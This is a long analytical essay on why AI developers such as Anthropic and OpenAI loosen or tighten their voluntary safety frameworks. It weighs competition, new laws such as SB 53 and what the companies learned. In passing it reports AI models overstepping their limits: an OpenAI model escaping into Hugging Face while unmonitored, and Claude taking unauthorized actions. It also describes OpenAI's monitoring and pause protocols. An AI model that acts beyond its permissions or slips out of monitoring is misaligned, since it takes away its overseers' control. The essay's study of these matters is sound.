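A company that preferred not to be regulated could still blame the government for failing to regulate, so Anthropic's complaint does not by itself show that it wants regulation. Anthropic has at least given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and it endorsed California's SB 53 when much of the industry did not. But SB 53 would not have made any rival pause, so supporting it was a much smaller sacrifice than supporting the kind of rule whose absence Anthropic regrets.

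Events since February have mostly borne out Anthropic's pessimism about Washington. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for Congress that, according to Gallagher, would override state AI laws without federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. In the states, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Axios concluded from the Future of Life Institute's summer index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. Axios is right about the order of events, but companies might have loosened their promises even faster if they had expected a law to enforce them.

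### The White House commitments that disappeared

A smaller episode seemed to show a company adjusting its promises to a new president. In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its Transparency Hub, the web page where it tracks its voluntary promises. Anthropic had accepted those commitments under Biden in July 2023.

People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) places the removal in the context of Trump's first weeks in office. Trump had told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and several technology companies had deleted language about diversity from their websites. Some of the text removed from Anthropic's page was about research on bias and discrimination, so it was reasonable to suspect a connection.

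Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied to the Midas Project that removing the White House commitments from the company's hub "isn't a change in substance", that the company still followed them, and that it was working on a fix. Anthropic did restore them, and the version of the hub last updated on 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary promises. Trump was still president, so if Anthropic had removed them out of fear of the new administration, that fear had apparently passed within six months.

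The details don't fit a political motive very well either. The missing text included a promise to share information about managing AI risks, which has little to do with ideological bias. Commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which also dated from Biden's White House, stayed on the page. Clark's explanation is therefore probably true, but nobody can check whether Anthropic would have restored the list if a watchdog had not noticed.

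Anthropic changed the web page but not the RSP, its safety framework, and not all of the other companies that had accepted the commitments made the same change. The case is mostly useful as a warning about how quickly people can attribute a political motive to a website edit.

### What the new laws ask for

Governments have changed safety frameworks more visibly where they have acted. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

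Mayer Brown (2025) lists three other main duties for developers: publishing a report before they offer a new frontier model to others, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents to that office. The law also protects some employees who raise concerns.

SB 53 leaves the substance of the framework to the company. It does not set capability thresholds or specify which safeguards must follow when a model crosses one. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A company can therefore legally weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

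New York's RAISE Act likewise requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. The Code is more specific about scope and requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

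These laws make it riskier for a company to publish a promise it might not keep. Breaking a purely voluntary commitment brings bad publicity, but under SB 53 the company can also be fined, and the law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements may now lead to civil liability. If a company is unsure whether it would keep a promise like "we will stop training", a cautious lawyer's safest advice is to remove it or put it somewhere the law does not apply.

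The penalties are small, however. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. For models used only internally, companies would give the state confidential summaries of their assessments instead of publishing them.

### Anthropic's second framework

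When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it gave the RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise and welcomed the prospect of companies being "legally held to this standard". It could have used the RSP to comply, but on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that no other major AI company had yet detailed its compliance plans.

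Gallagher thinks Anthropic did this so that regulators could not enforce its detailed commitments, which remain in the RSP. In her account, the new framework, which regulators can enforce, is vague and "significantly thinner" than the RSP, and it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

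The company describes the division differently. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that the new document will cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP will remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires. A good argument for this separation is that if every ambitious goal in the RSP carried a possible fine, Anthropic's lawyers would have a reason to make the RSP less ambitious.

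In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". Less than ten weeks later, it abandoned its pause pledge and gave competition as a reason. It explained the change publicly and at length, so it kept to the letter of what it had praised. But the law was not the reason for this openness, because the pledge was in the document Anthropic had kept outside the law.

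By December, drafts close to version 3.0 were circulating within Anthropic. Whoever decided to keep the RSP separate may well have known that the company was about to drop the policy's central promise. If Anthropic had made the old RSP its legal framework, it would have had to keep that promise under threat of penalties until the rewrite was ready, then justify the change under state law. This fits Gallagher's suspicion, but it would also have been odd to adopt a document for legal purposes just before replacing it.

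Gallagher's argument is in tension with her claim that a maximum fine of $1 million does little to deter companies of this size, because such a fine would also give them little reason to write a thinner document. Her two claims can both be true if Anthropic cares less about the fine than about a public finding that it broke the law, which seems plausible for a company that sells itself on safety. If so, the effect she describes comes mostly from concern about reputation, and a higher fine might make frameworks even thinner unless the law also set a minimum standard for them.

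The compliance framework can't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. Once the RSP was a separate voluntary policy, breaking the pledge would not have violated the company's legal framework, so Anthropic had less legal reason to delete it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may be an exception, because it covers developers' statements about catastrophic risk in general. Under that ban, it might have been risky to leave in print a pledge that a company's leaders no longer expected to keep. Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

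### Broader documents, softer promises

The Future of Life Institute has observed that companies published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines neared, which seems to contradict Gallagher. The timing of xAI's new framework supports this observation. The company issued it on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared in the text that it complied with the law. Legal deadlines are better evidence of a cause than model launches because they are rare and known in advance, and here the law required this kind of document by that day.

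Both observations can be right, because a framework can cover more risks while promising less about each. Anthropic's two documents show the difference. Its Transparency Hub update of 23 July 2026 describes their current scope.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary policy and recommendations for the industry | Compliance with SB 53 and other regulations |
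| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Other risks | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Safeguards | Thresholds matched to specific security and release measures | Risk tiers with a general approach to safeguards; none binding, according to Gallagher |

Anthropic removed radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from the RSP without explanation, but its compliance framework covers all three, so it may have seen no need to cover them twice. SB 53 includes all three in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a compliance document could not easily leave them out. Anthropic had promised California an account of how it handles cyberattacks, but someone who read only the RSP would think it had stopped worrying about them.

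Changes in how companies treat harmful manipulation also point to European influence. Anthropic did not name this risk in the December announcement but listed it by July, most likely because of the EU's Code. Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in September 2025, about two months after the EU published the Code, though the company may have been planning to do so anyway.

xAI is a useful comparison because it put its safety policy and its legal compliance in a single document and so could not keep its stricter promises elsewhere. If penalties make companies promise less, its text should have become weaker when the law arrived. At first it did not. By Zhu's count, the December version weakened few existing commitments, but the version of June 2026, which draws on the EU's Code, changed many more and mostly weakened them. One company's experience can't settle the matter, though.

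The laws have also influenced how Anthropic writes its voluntary promises. It wrote that its use of self-graded goals in version 3.0 "borrows from the transparency approach" it had been recommending to legislators. Under a transparency law, a company must tell the public what it plans to do, and the public judges whether that is enough. Anthropic says it publishes much more detail than the law requires.

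Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees the laws' lack of detail as a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the standards, but she objects to leaving the job to the companies. Her model is American accounting, in which a federal regulator oversees an expert non-profit that writes the rules. For AI, she points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government would set the outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

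Until something like that exists, governments and AI companies will keep influencing each other. Karnofsky has noticed in his policy discussions that legislators find it much easier to require a practice that some developer already follows. A company that loosens its voluntary framework may therefore also lower the standard that the next law sets for everyone else.

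## The case that companies revise because they learn

A company may also rewrite a safety framework because the old one was wrong. According to the learning explanation, the first frameworks were guesses about dangers that hardly existed yet, and companies could find out which rules worked only by trying to follow them. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models did little except chat. By the time it published version 3.0, they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks on their own. An unchanged policy would mean either that its drafters had guessed remarkably well or that the company had ignored these developments.

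A company that has learned something should be able to name the rule that failed and describe what went wrong. Its corrections should also tighten some rules as well as loosen others, since some of the early rules were presumably too weak.

### What Anthropic learned by following its policy

Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of what the company learned. He describes successes as well as failures, which makes his account more convincing than one that only lists reasons to drop a rule.

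The main success was a set of filters. ASL-3 required Anthropic to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to build good filters, run them cheaply inside its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and ensure that other companies offering Claude on their platforms used the same protections. This work fell to teams with different managers and priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very similar to the RSP. Anthropic concluded that the standard was feasible at a reasonable cost, though Karnofsky is unsure whether the standard was worth all the effort.

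The policy worked less well for security. It did lead Anthropic to invest more, particularly in limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Karnofsky thinks one reading was achievable but not ambitious, while another was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. Somebody was bound to rewrite such an unclear standard eventually, which makes the May 2025 footnote look a little more innocent, but that does not explain why the change came eight days before a launch.

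Anthropic could not have met the requirements above ASL-3 in time without a long pause. Karnofsky drew the lesson that a company should set itself ambitious but achievable goals. When Anthropic wrote the old policy, it started by asking what would make the risk low. For the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, it asked the people who would do the work whether they thought each goal was possible.

Experience can show that a company is unable to meet a standard, but not that the standard was unnecessary. If nobody can yet build the safeguards that would keep a model's risk low, a company has as much reason to stop as to lower the standard. Anthropic lowered its standard because it believed that stopping alone would do no good, which is a belief about competitors and governments. Learning therefore explains how Anthropic discovered it had a problem, but explaining why it responded by lowering the standard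 also requires the other explanations.

### Tests that settle nothing

An if-then rule works only if someone can tell when its condition has been met. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", citing biology as an example. Claude passes most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge of biology.

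Better evidence takes much longer to collect. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, which Karnofsky describes as a randomised controlled trial, meaning that participants are randomly assigned different kinds of help. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky says that more than nine months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they guard against was high.

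The ambiguity also undermined Anthropic's plan to persuade other developers and governments with its test results, because the company could say only that it was no longer sure a model was safe. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince everyone else.

Anthropic's explanation is credible because it had these doubts about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, long before it used them to justify rewriting the policy. OpenAI later ran into the same difficulty with Astra. In August 2026, it wrote only that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it needed more than three weeks of further testing to reach a firmer conclusion.

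However, uncertainty is a poor reason to give up a pause pledge. Under its old policy, Anthropic already applied the stronger safeguards in uncertain cases, and this worked well with Opus 4 because those safeguards were ready. The safeguards for the next level would not have been ready, so the same rule could have stopped the company for years because of an inconclusive test. The prospect of such a long pause had become intolerable, more than the ambiguity itself.

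### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky claims that the old policy put Anthropic under pressure to declare dangerous abilities absent. If he is right, a stricter rule can make a company less safe. When a positive finding could halt the company for years, the people who choose the tests and interpret unclear results may lean towards the convenient answer, even without lying.

His remedy is to separate the finding from the penalty. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to describe the level of risk in a Risk Report, but not to prove that it meets a particular standard. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. He had already seen some benefit from publishing a report on the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. When colleagues proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer, somebody would often point out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

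Another way to remove the pressure would be to have outsiders do the assessing while keeping the penalty. Anthropic's Version 3.0 partly does this by requiring outside review of Risk Reports in certain circumstances, but only once models are extremely capable. Karnofsky says the company wanted to start earlier but was reluctant to promise something so new, in case it could not find suitable reviewers. He also admits that the drafters ran short of time to work out a better threshold for requiring review.

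### Analysts who accept part of the case

Williams and Freund of GovAI accept that Anthropic is better off admitting its constraints than keeping a pledge it would not follow. Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR and read an early draft of version 3.0, told TIME that the change was understandable, but that Anthropic had moved into a kind of triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. On this reading, the company has learned that the science its policy depended on does not exist yet.

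Painter also warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise little by little without any single moment setting off an alarm. Each Risk Report could find slightly more risk than the one before, and each increase could seem too small to stop for. Even an arbitrary threshold forces people to make a decision on a particular day. The warning carries some weight because METR helped to invent these policies and has no obvious wish to see them fail.

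The evidence for learning is more mixed at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman reviewed the company's April 2025 framework soon after it came out. AI Lab Watch called the new text "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", the risks that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had a clearer idea of how its tests and safeguards fitted together. He also welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the old framework had covered in one sentence that he found extremely frustrating.

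His main complaint was that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard works, so he did not consider the text "much of a commitment". Evidently, a company can get better at thinking about a risk while promising little about it. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity, where OpenAI ran into trouble the following year.

### SaferAI's downgrade of Anthropic

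If companies mainly revise because they learn, their rules should become more precise as they gain experience. SaferAI concluded in October 2024 that Anthropic's had become less precise. After Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, SaferAI cut its recent rating of the company's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, which put Anthropic in the "weak" category alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

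SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. Under the old policy, a model counted as showing early signs of autonomy if it succeeded at half the tasks on a list. The new test was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress. An outsider could in principle have checked the old test by running the tasks, but only Anthropic is in a good position to apply the new one.

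A defender of the change could answer that the 50% figure was itself a guess, and that a vague question about the right danger is better than a precise one about the wrong danger. SaferAI's method rewards firm, specific promises, so a company gets no credit for dropping a specific rule that did not measure anything important. But a company that finds a flaw in one number can also publish a better one. Regardless of what the company has learned, it gains discretion whenever it replaces a figure with a judgement.

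Zhu's coding of the same update is consistent with SaferAI's rating, since most of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Learning could still explain this pattern if Anthropic's early guesses were too strict more often than too lax, and they probably were. The company had assumed that tests would give clear answers and that governments would step in, and both assumptions led it to promise too much. Honest corrections would then mostly loosen the text, whereas corrections to more balanced guesses would tighten it about as often. Lessons about new dangers would appear as new commitments, and Zhu found many of those.

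### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

OpenAI's conduct since August 2026 is the best evidence that experience can also make a company stricter. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had been wrong to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which left some models that used tools unmonitored. According to The Next Web, it was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who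 are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

These measures require substantial computing power and delay development. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. In August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended.

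All of this is what learning should look like, since the company can name the failure, has a remedy that fits it and admits a downside. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI stressed that the measures were part of a broader tightening as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI didn't need to learn anything new to adopt some of the August measures, because with Astra it was largely following its existing rule for Critical models. But the break-in revealed a gap in that rule, since the model that got into Hugging Face had no Critical rating and did harm before its release.

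OpenAI has since gone further in its public statements. In September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This documentation would be modelled on the safety cases used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI conceded that it could not yet make its own safety cases as rigorous. In November, it described a sequence of protections: isolation of models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and defences against misuse after release.

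OpenAI had still not published the new framework it promised by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version remained in force and the trackers had no new text to grade. OpenAI has tightened its practice but not yet revised its policy, and it could relax the practice again without changing the framework. A count like Zhu's would not include this episode.

The new strictness may also have causes other than learning. The break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic brought both companies heavy scrutiny. Fortune (2026) wrote that they now appeared to be competing to be more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. This pressure gives a company reasons to announce stricter rules whether or not it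 thinks the old ones were wrong, but much less reason to devote a fifth more computing power to monitoring it considers useless.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic also tightened its practice in 2026, at first after incidents of its own, and the link between experience and response is as clear there as at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet before returning to its old job.

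The decision that Anthropic announced on 30 November is harder to classify. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation given by Amodei, the chief executive. He wrote that the next generation of models called for "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay.

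If that is right, Anthropic acted before anything went wrong, which is what a safety policy is supposed to achieve. It also means outsiders can't cite an incident as the reason for the change. In the paragraph about the delay, Amodei says the reason was a higher standard, but he doesn't mention any test result or discovery that made the old standard look too low, so it is hard to say what the company had learned.

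Politics may have played a part, since a company that asks legislators to slow the whole industry down is more persuasive if it has slowed down a little itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay follows one from September that called for slower AI development. In the new essay, Amodei proposes principles for legislation and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration that the company believes in them.

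The timing was also commercially convenient. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers the announcement, which came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to deter buyers in the initial sale. That may be a coincidence, and a delay can still worry shareholders.

Ordinary competition doesn't explain the delay well. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As recently as October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's share prospectus, that it would not pace itself unless the rest of the industry did too. Amodei does believe competition can also push companies toward safety. He tells recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down,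 and says those companies then tend to become much more interested in the practice.

The delay fits what Karnofsky had said in February. He thought that pausing alone might be a good idea in some future circumstances, but he could not describe them precisely enough to make a promise. Nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, it did slow down alone, for a period it chose. A critic could fairly reply that six weeks is much shorter than the years the old pledge might have demanded, and that nobody could have held Anthropic to even those six weeks.

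### A test of Karnofsky's claim

If admitting that a model was dangerous had serious consequences for Anthropic under the old policy, the company should find such admissions easier now that the consequences are milder. It made one in an amendment to its share prospectus dated 10 November 2026, where it wrote that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

The policy offers two ways to meet that threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think it is close to building. The other is the doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" such a doubling, and it relied on expectation, basing its decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

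The declaration followed three months of shifting statements. Zinner (2026) compared the successive versions of the prospectus with Anthropic's August Risk Report in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR had studied the same report, with access to a private version, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
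|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Progress has sped up, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | First prospectus | Anthropic may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | That has already happened in the past; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | It is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
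| 9 November | Safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by what it expects |

The last row supports Karnofsky. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, although it did not believe its newest model met it. Under the old policy, a comparable finding would probably have obliged the company to protect its models against theft by states, which it could not do. Under the new policy, such a finding leads mostly to steps Anthropic had already planned, such as keeping central records of its critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

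The August report suggests the opposite. Version 3.0 had removed the heavy penalty months earlier, yet METR thought the public report understated how much progress had accelerated. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had correctly written that the factor was less than 2, but readers of the public text could not have known how close it was. METR agreed that the models of that time posed a low catastrophic risk. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations also leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. The report was therefore defensible, but it was not the frank account that Karnofsky had hoped weaker penalties would bring. Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could speed up other developers, which may partly explain the lack of frankness.

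Several other things could explain why Anthropic changed its position in November:

- Its research may really have sped up. In its METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.
- METR published both of its assessments five days before the declaration, and it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep presenting the threshold as something still ahead.
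- The risk of lawsuits from investors gives the company's lawyers good reason to disclose too much in a prospectus rather than too little. Zinner found the declaration in the filing but no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.
- The declaration may have pleased investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It could use some good news, since Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, had just reported a loss from the first amendment.

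The first of these would be learning in the plainest sense, but outsiders can check it only in part because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As Zinner notes, the redactions included forecasts for future models. The declaration relies on forecasts of this kind.

OpenAI's example complicates Karnofsky's argument. In September 2026 it rated Astra Critical under a framework that still attached burdensome requirements to that rating, while much of its work on the model was on hold. The requirements did not stop OpenAI from giving the rating, though after the break-in at Hugging Face it would have had trouble persuading anyone that its models were harmless. Anthropic has not faced a similar choice since February because it had already removed such requirements from its own policy.

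## Where the analysts disagree, and how strong their evidence is

Analysts explain the same revisions with very different kinds of evidence, and several offer no explanation at all.

| Analyst or body | Driver named | Kind of evidence | Weight it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, Anthropic | Competition | Company statement | Moderate: he knows the reasons but has an interest in how they sound |
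| Karnofsky, Anthropic | Mainly learning | Company statement, with a drafting history | Moderate: detailed and partly self-critical, but with the same interest |
| Williams and Freund, GovAI | Competition | Company statement; comparison of two versions | Strong on what changed; the motive comes from Anthropic |
| Mowshowitz | Competition, with reservations | Company statements | Little beyond the statements themselves |
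| Gallagher, the Midas Project | Competition; legal risk for Anthropic's compliance framework | Company statements; cases at product launches | Fair: real cases, but from a log of suspected breaches |
| Hermle and Leicht | Competition and investors | A prediction from 2024 | Fair: it came true, but other causes would have produced the same result |
| Future of Life Institute | Competition | Comparison across four companies | Strong that pause pledges weakened, weak on why |
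| Williams and colleagues | None stated; competition plausible | Wording of clauses at six companies | Strong on what companies allow themselves, weak on motive |
| AI Lab Watch | Commercial timing and cost | Timing of one footnote | Fair on the date, weak on the motive |
| Greenblatt | None stated; suspects the launch | Timing and wording of the same footnote | Fair on the date, weak on the motive |
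| Engadget | Hints at politics | Two events on one day | Very little |
| Painter, METR | Learning | Reading of an early draft | Moderate: an informed outsider, but brief |
| SaferAI | None stated | Scores for wording | None on motive |
| Zhu | None stated | Comparison across seven companies | Strong on direction, none on cause |
| Barkett and colleagues | None stated | A proposed test | None until somebody runs it |

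More analysts attribute safety policy changes to competition than to any other cause, but Kaplan, Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz, and Gallagher all rely heavily on what people at Anthropic said about a single revision. Their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four. None of the analysts in the table relies on board minutes or internal correspondence.

### Is an admission of competitive pressure a confession or an excuse?

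Kaplan blamed competitors for the end of the pause pledge, which invited the charge that Anthropic breaks promises once keeping them hurts the company. Anthropic could instead have kept the pledge and quietly interpreted it narrowly at a later launch, as OpenAI arguably did with its cybersecurity rule, and outsiders would have struggled to prove a breach. The best reason to believe Kaplan's explanation is that Anthropic announced the change and argued for it in public.

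In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) describes the claim to "race more safely than the competition" as the excuse AI companies use. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less carefully, but he thinks a company that does so must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. Showing that competition is real does little to answer this objection, because Soares doesn't deny it.

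Anthropic's attempts to change those circumstances have been uneven. In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic opened its safety practices to outsiders (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). On 16 October Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that it arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model even harder than it already was. He thought it read like business interests winning out over safety.

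Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language. Cimino said that some of Amodei's proposals for slowing down were too new to include, and that Anthropic would revise the parts of the draft that override state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people assume a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, so Anthropic seemed content with much less than its public warnings call for.

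The leaked draft is better evidence than most of what either side cites, because a company held back only by competition should want a strict law. Anthropic's lobbyists may have written what they thought Congress would pass, but the draft still makes the admission seem less complete.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up with Amodei's calls for restraint. The finding is weak evidence about whether Anthropic is really trapped in a race, because a company would speed up while asking everyone to slow down whether it was trapped or only pretending to be.

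In the online discussion of version 3.0, one critic was astonished that people could analyse Anthropic's reasons at such length without mentioning how much its leaders stood to gain from a stock market listing. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial interest too. Such an interest is a good reason to look at their conduct, though it doesn't make their reasons false.

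In Cimino's account of the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block first and argue about it later. If Anthropic lobbied for a power like that over its own models as well as its competitors' when Congress got close to a vote, the evidence would favor "confession", while working to weaken such a power would make "excuse" the better description.

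### Does competition cause a revision or only make one likely?

People who call competition the cause can cite Anthropic's new text, which promises a delay only while the company has a significant lead. That condition would make no sense without rivals. But Anthropic had strong rivals throughout the life of the earlier pledge, which supports the view that competition is a background condition.

A made-up example shows that both can be right. Suppose a company with strong rivals has a 5% chance each month of dropping a burdensome pledge, and a company without rivals has a 1% chance. Over 29 months, which is how long Anthropic's pledge lasted, the first company would have about a 77% chance of dropping its pledge (1 − 0.95²⁹), and the second about a 25% chance (1 − 0.99²⁹). Competition would then greatly affect whether pledges survive, but it would not explain why a company dropped its pledge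 in February instead of June.

The dispute is therefore about how far apart the two rates are, and nobody has measured either. An Anthropic employee with no special say over the policy gave a reason to think they are fairly close. The employee thinks AI companies are unlikely to pause just because a policy requires it, and that if they did pause, it would be because they thought it was a good idea anyway, for the same reasons that led them to write the policy. If so, companies could drop a pledge for many reasons, whether or not they had rivals.

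Zhu's figures are also weak evidence that the race at the frontier is not the main reason companies loosen their policies. If it were, one might expect companies outside the race to loosen theirs less. But Naver, a South Korean internet company that is not among the developers of the most capable models, weakened its existing commitments about as often as the companies did overall. Microsoft, which relies partly on other companies' models, did so only slightly less often. The evidence for each of these two companies comes from one fairly small revision.

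Evidence on whether companies outside the race also revise their promises, particularly demanding ones, would help most to settle this disagreement. If those companies abandon pause pledges as often as Anthropic and its closest rivals do, competition at the frontier can't be the main cause. If they mostly keep them, the case that competition drives the changes would become much stronger than any statement by Kaplan could make it.

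### Does a pattern of loosening rule out learning?

If the early rules were mostly too strict, honest corrections would also loosen them. Zhu's 75% therefore can't settle the question without separate evidence of how strict those rules were.

There is some evidence in the case of protection against theft by states. Oliver Habryka, the critic to whom Anthropic staff had described the policy as binding, says he repeatedly told them that no company could achieve this protection and that Anthropic would end up changing the requirement before it had to meet it. He objected that the promise was unachievable on almost any view of the world, not that Anthropic would cut corners to stay competitive.

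That supports Karnofsky's claim that the old policy asked for too much. It is also awkward for him, because Habryka says that nearly every employee he spoke to dismissed the warning, and some told him to defer to the company's security chief. Habryka describes his own background in computer security as amateur. If he could see the problem at the start, Anthropic hardly needed two years of experience to discover it. The company may well have learned something, but it was something that outsiders had been telling it. (This is Habryka's recollection of mostly private conversations, and he has an interest in having been right.)

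Critics also object to the kind of change Anthropic made. One told Karnofsky that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments that had been the point of the policy. Karnofsky replied that other major projects he had worked on had changed until they were almost unrecognisable, and that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

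He is probably right about new policies in general. But many people had taken the pledge as binding, and GovAI's Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct them. A company can learn that a promise was a mistake and still owe something to the people who relied on it. So the dispute over whether the company broke trust is partly separate from the dispute over why it changed its policy.

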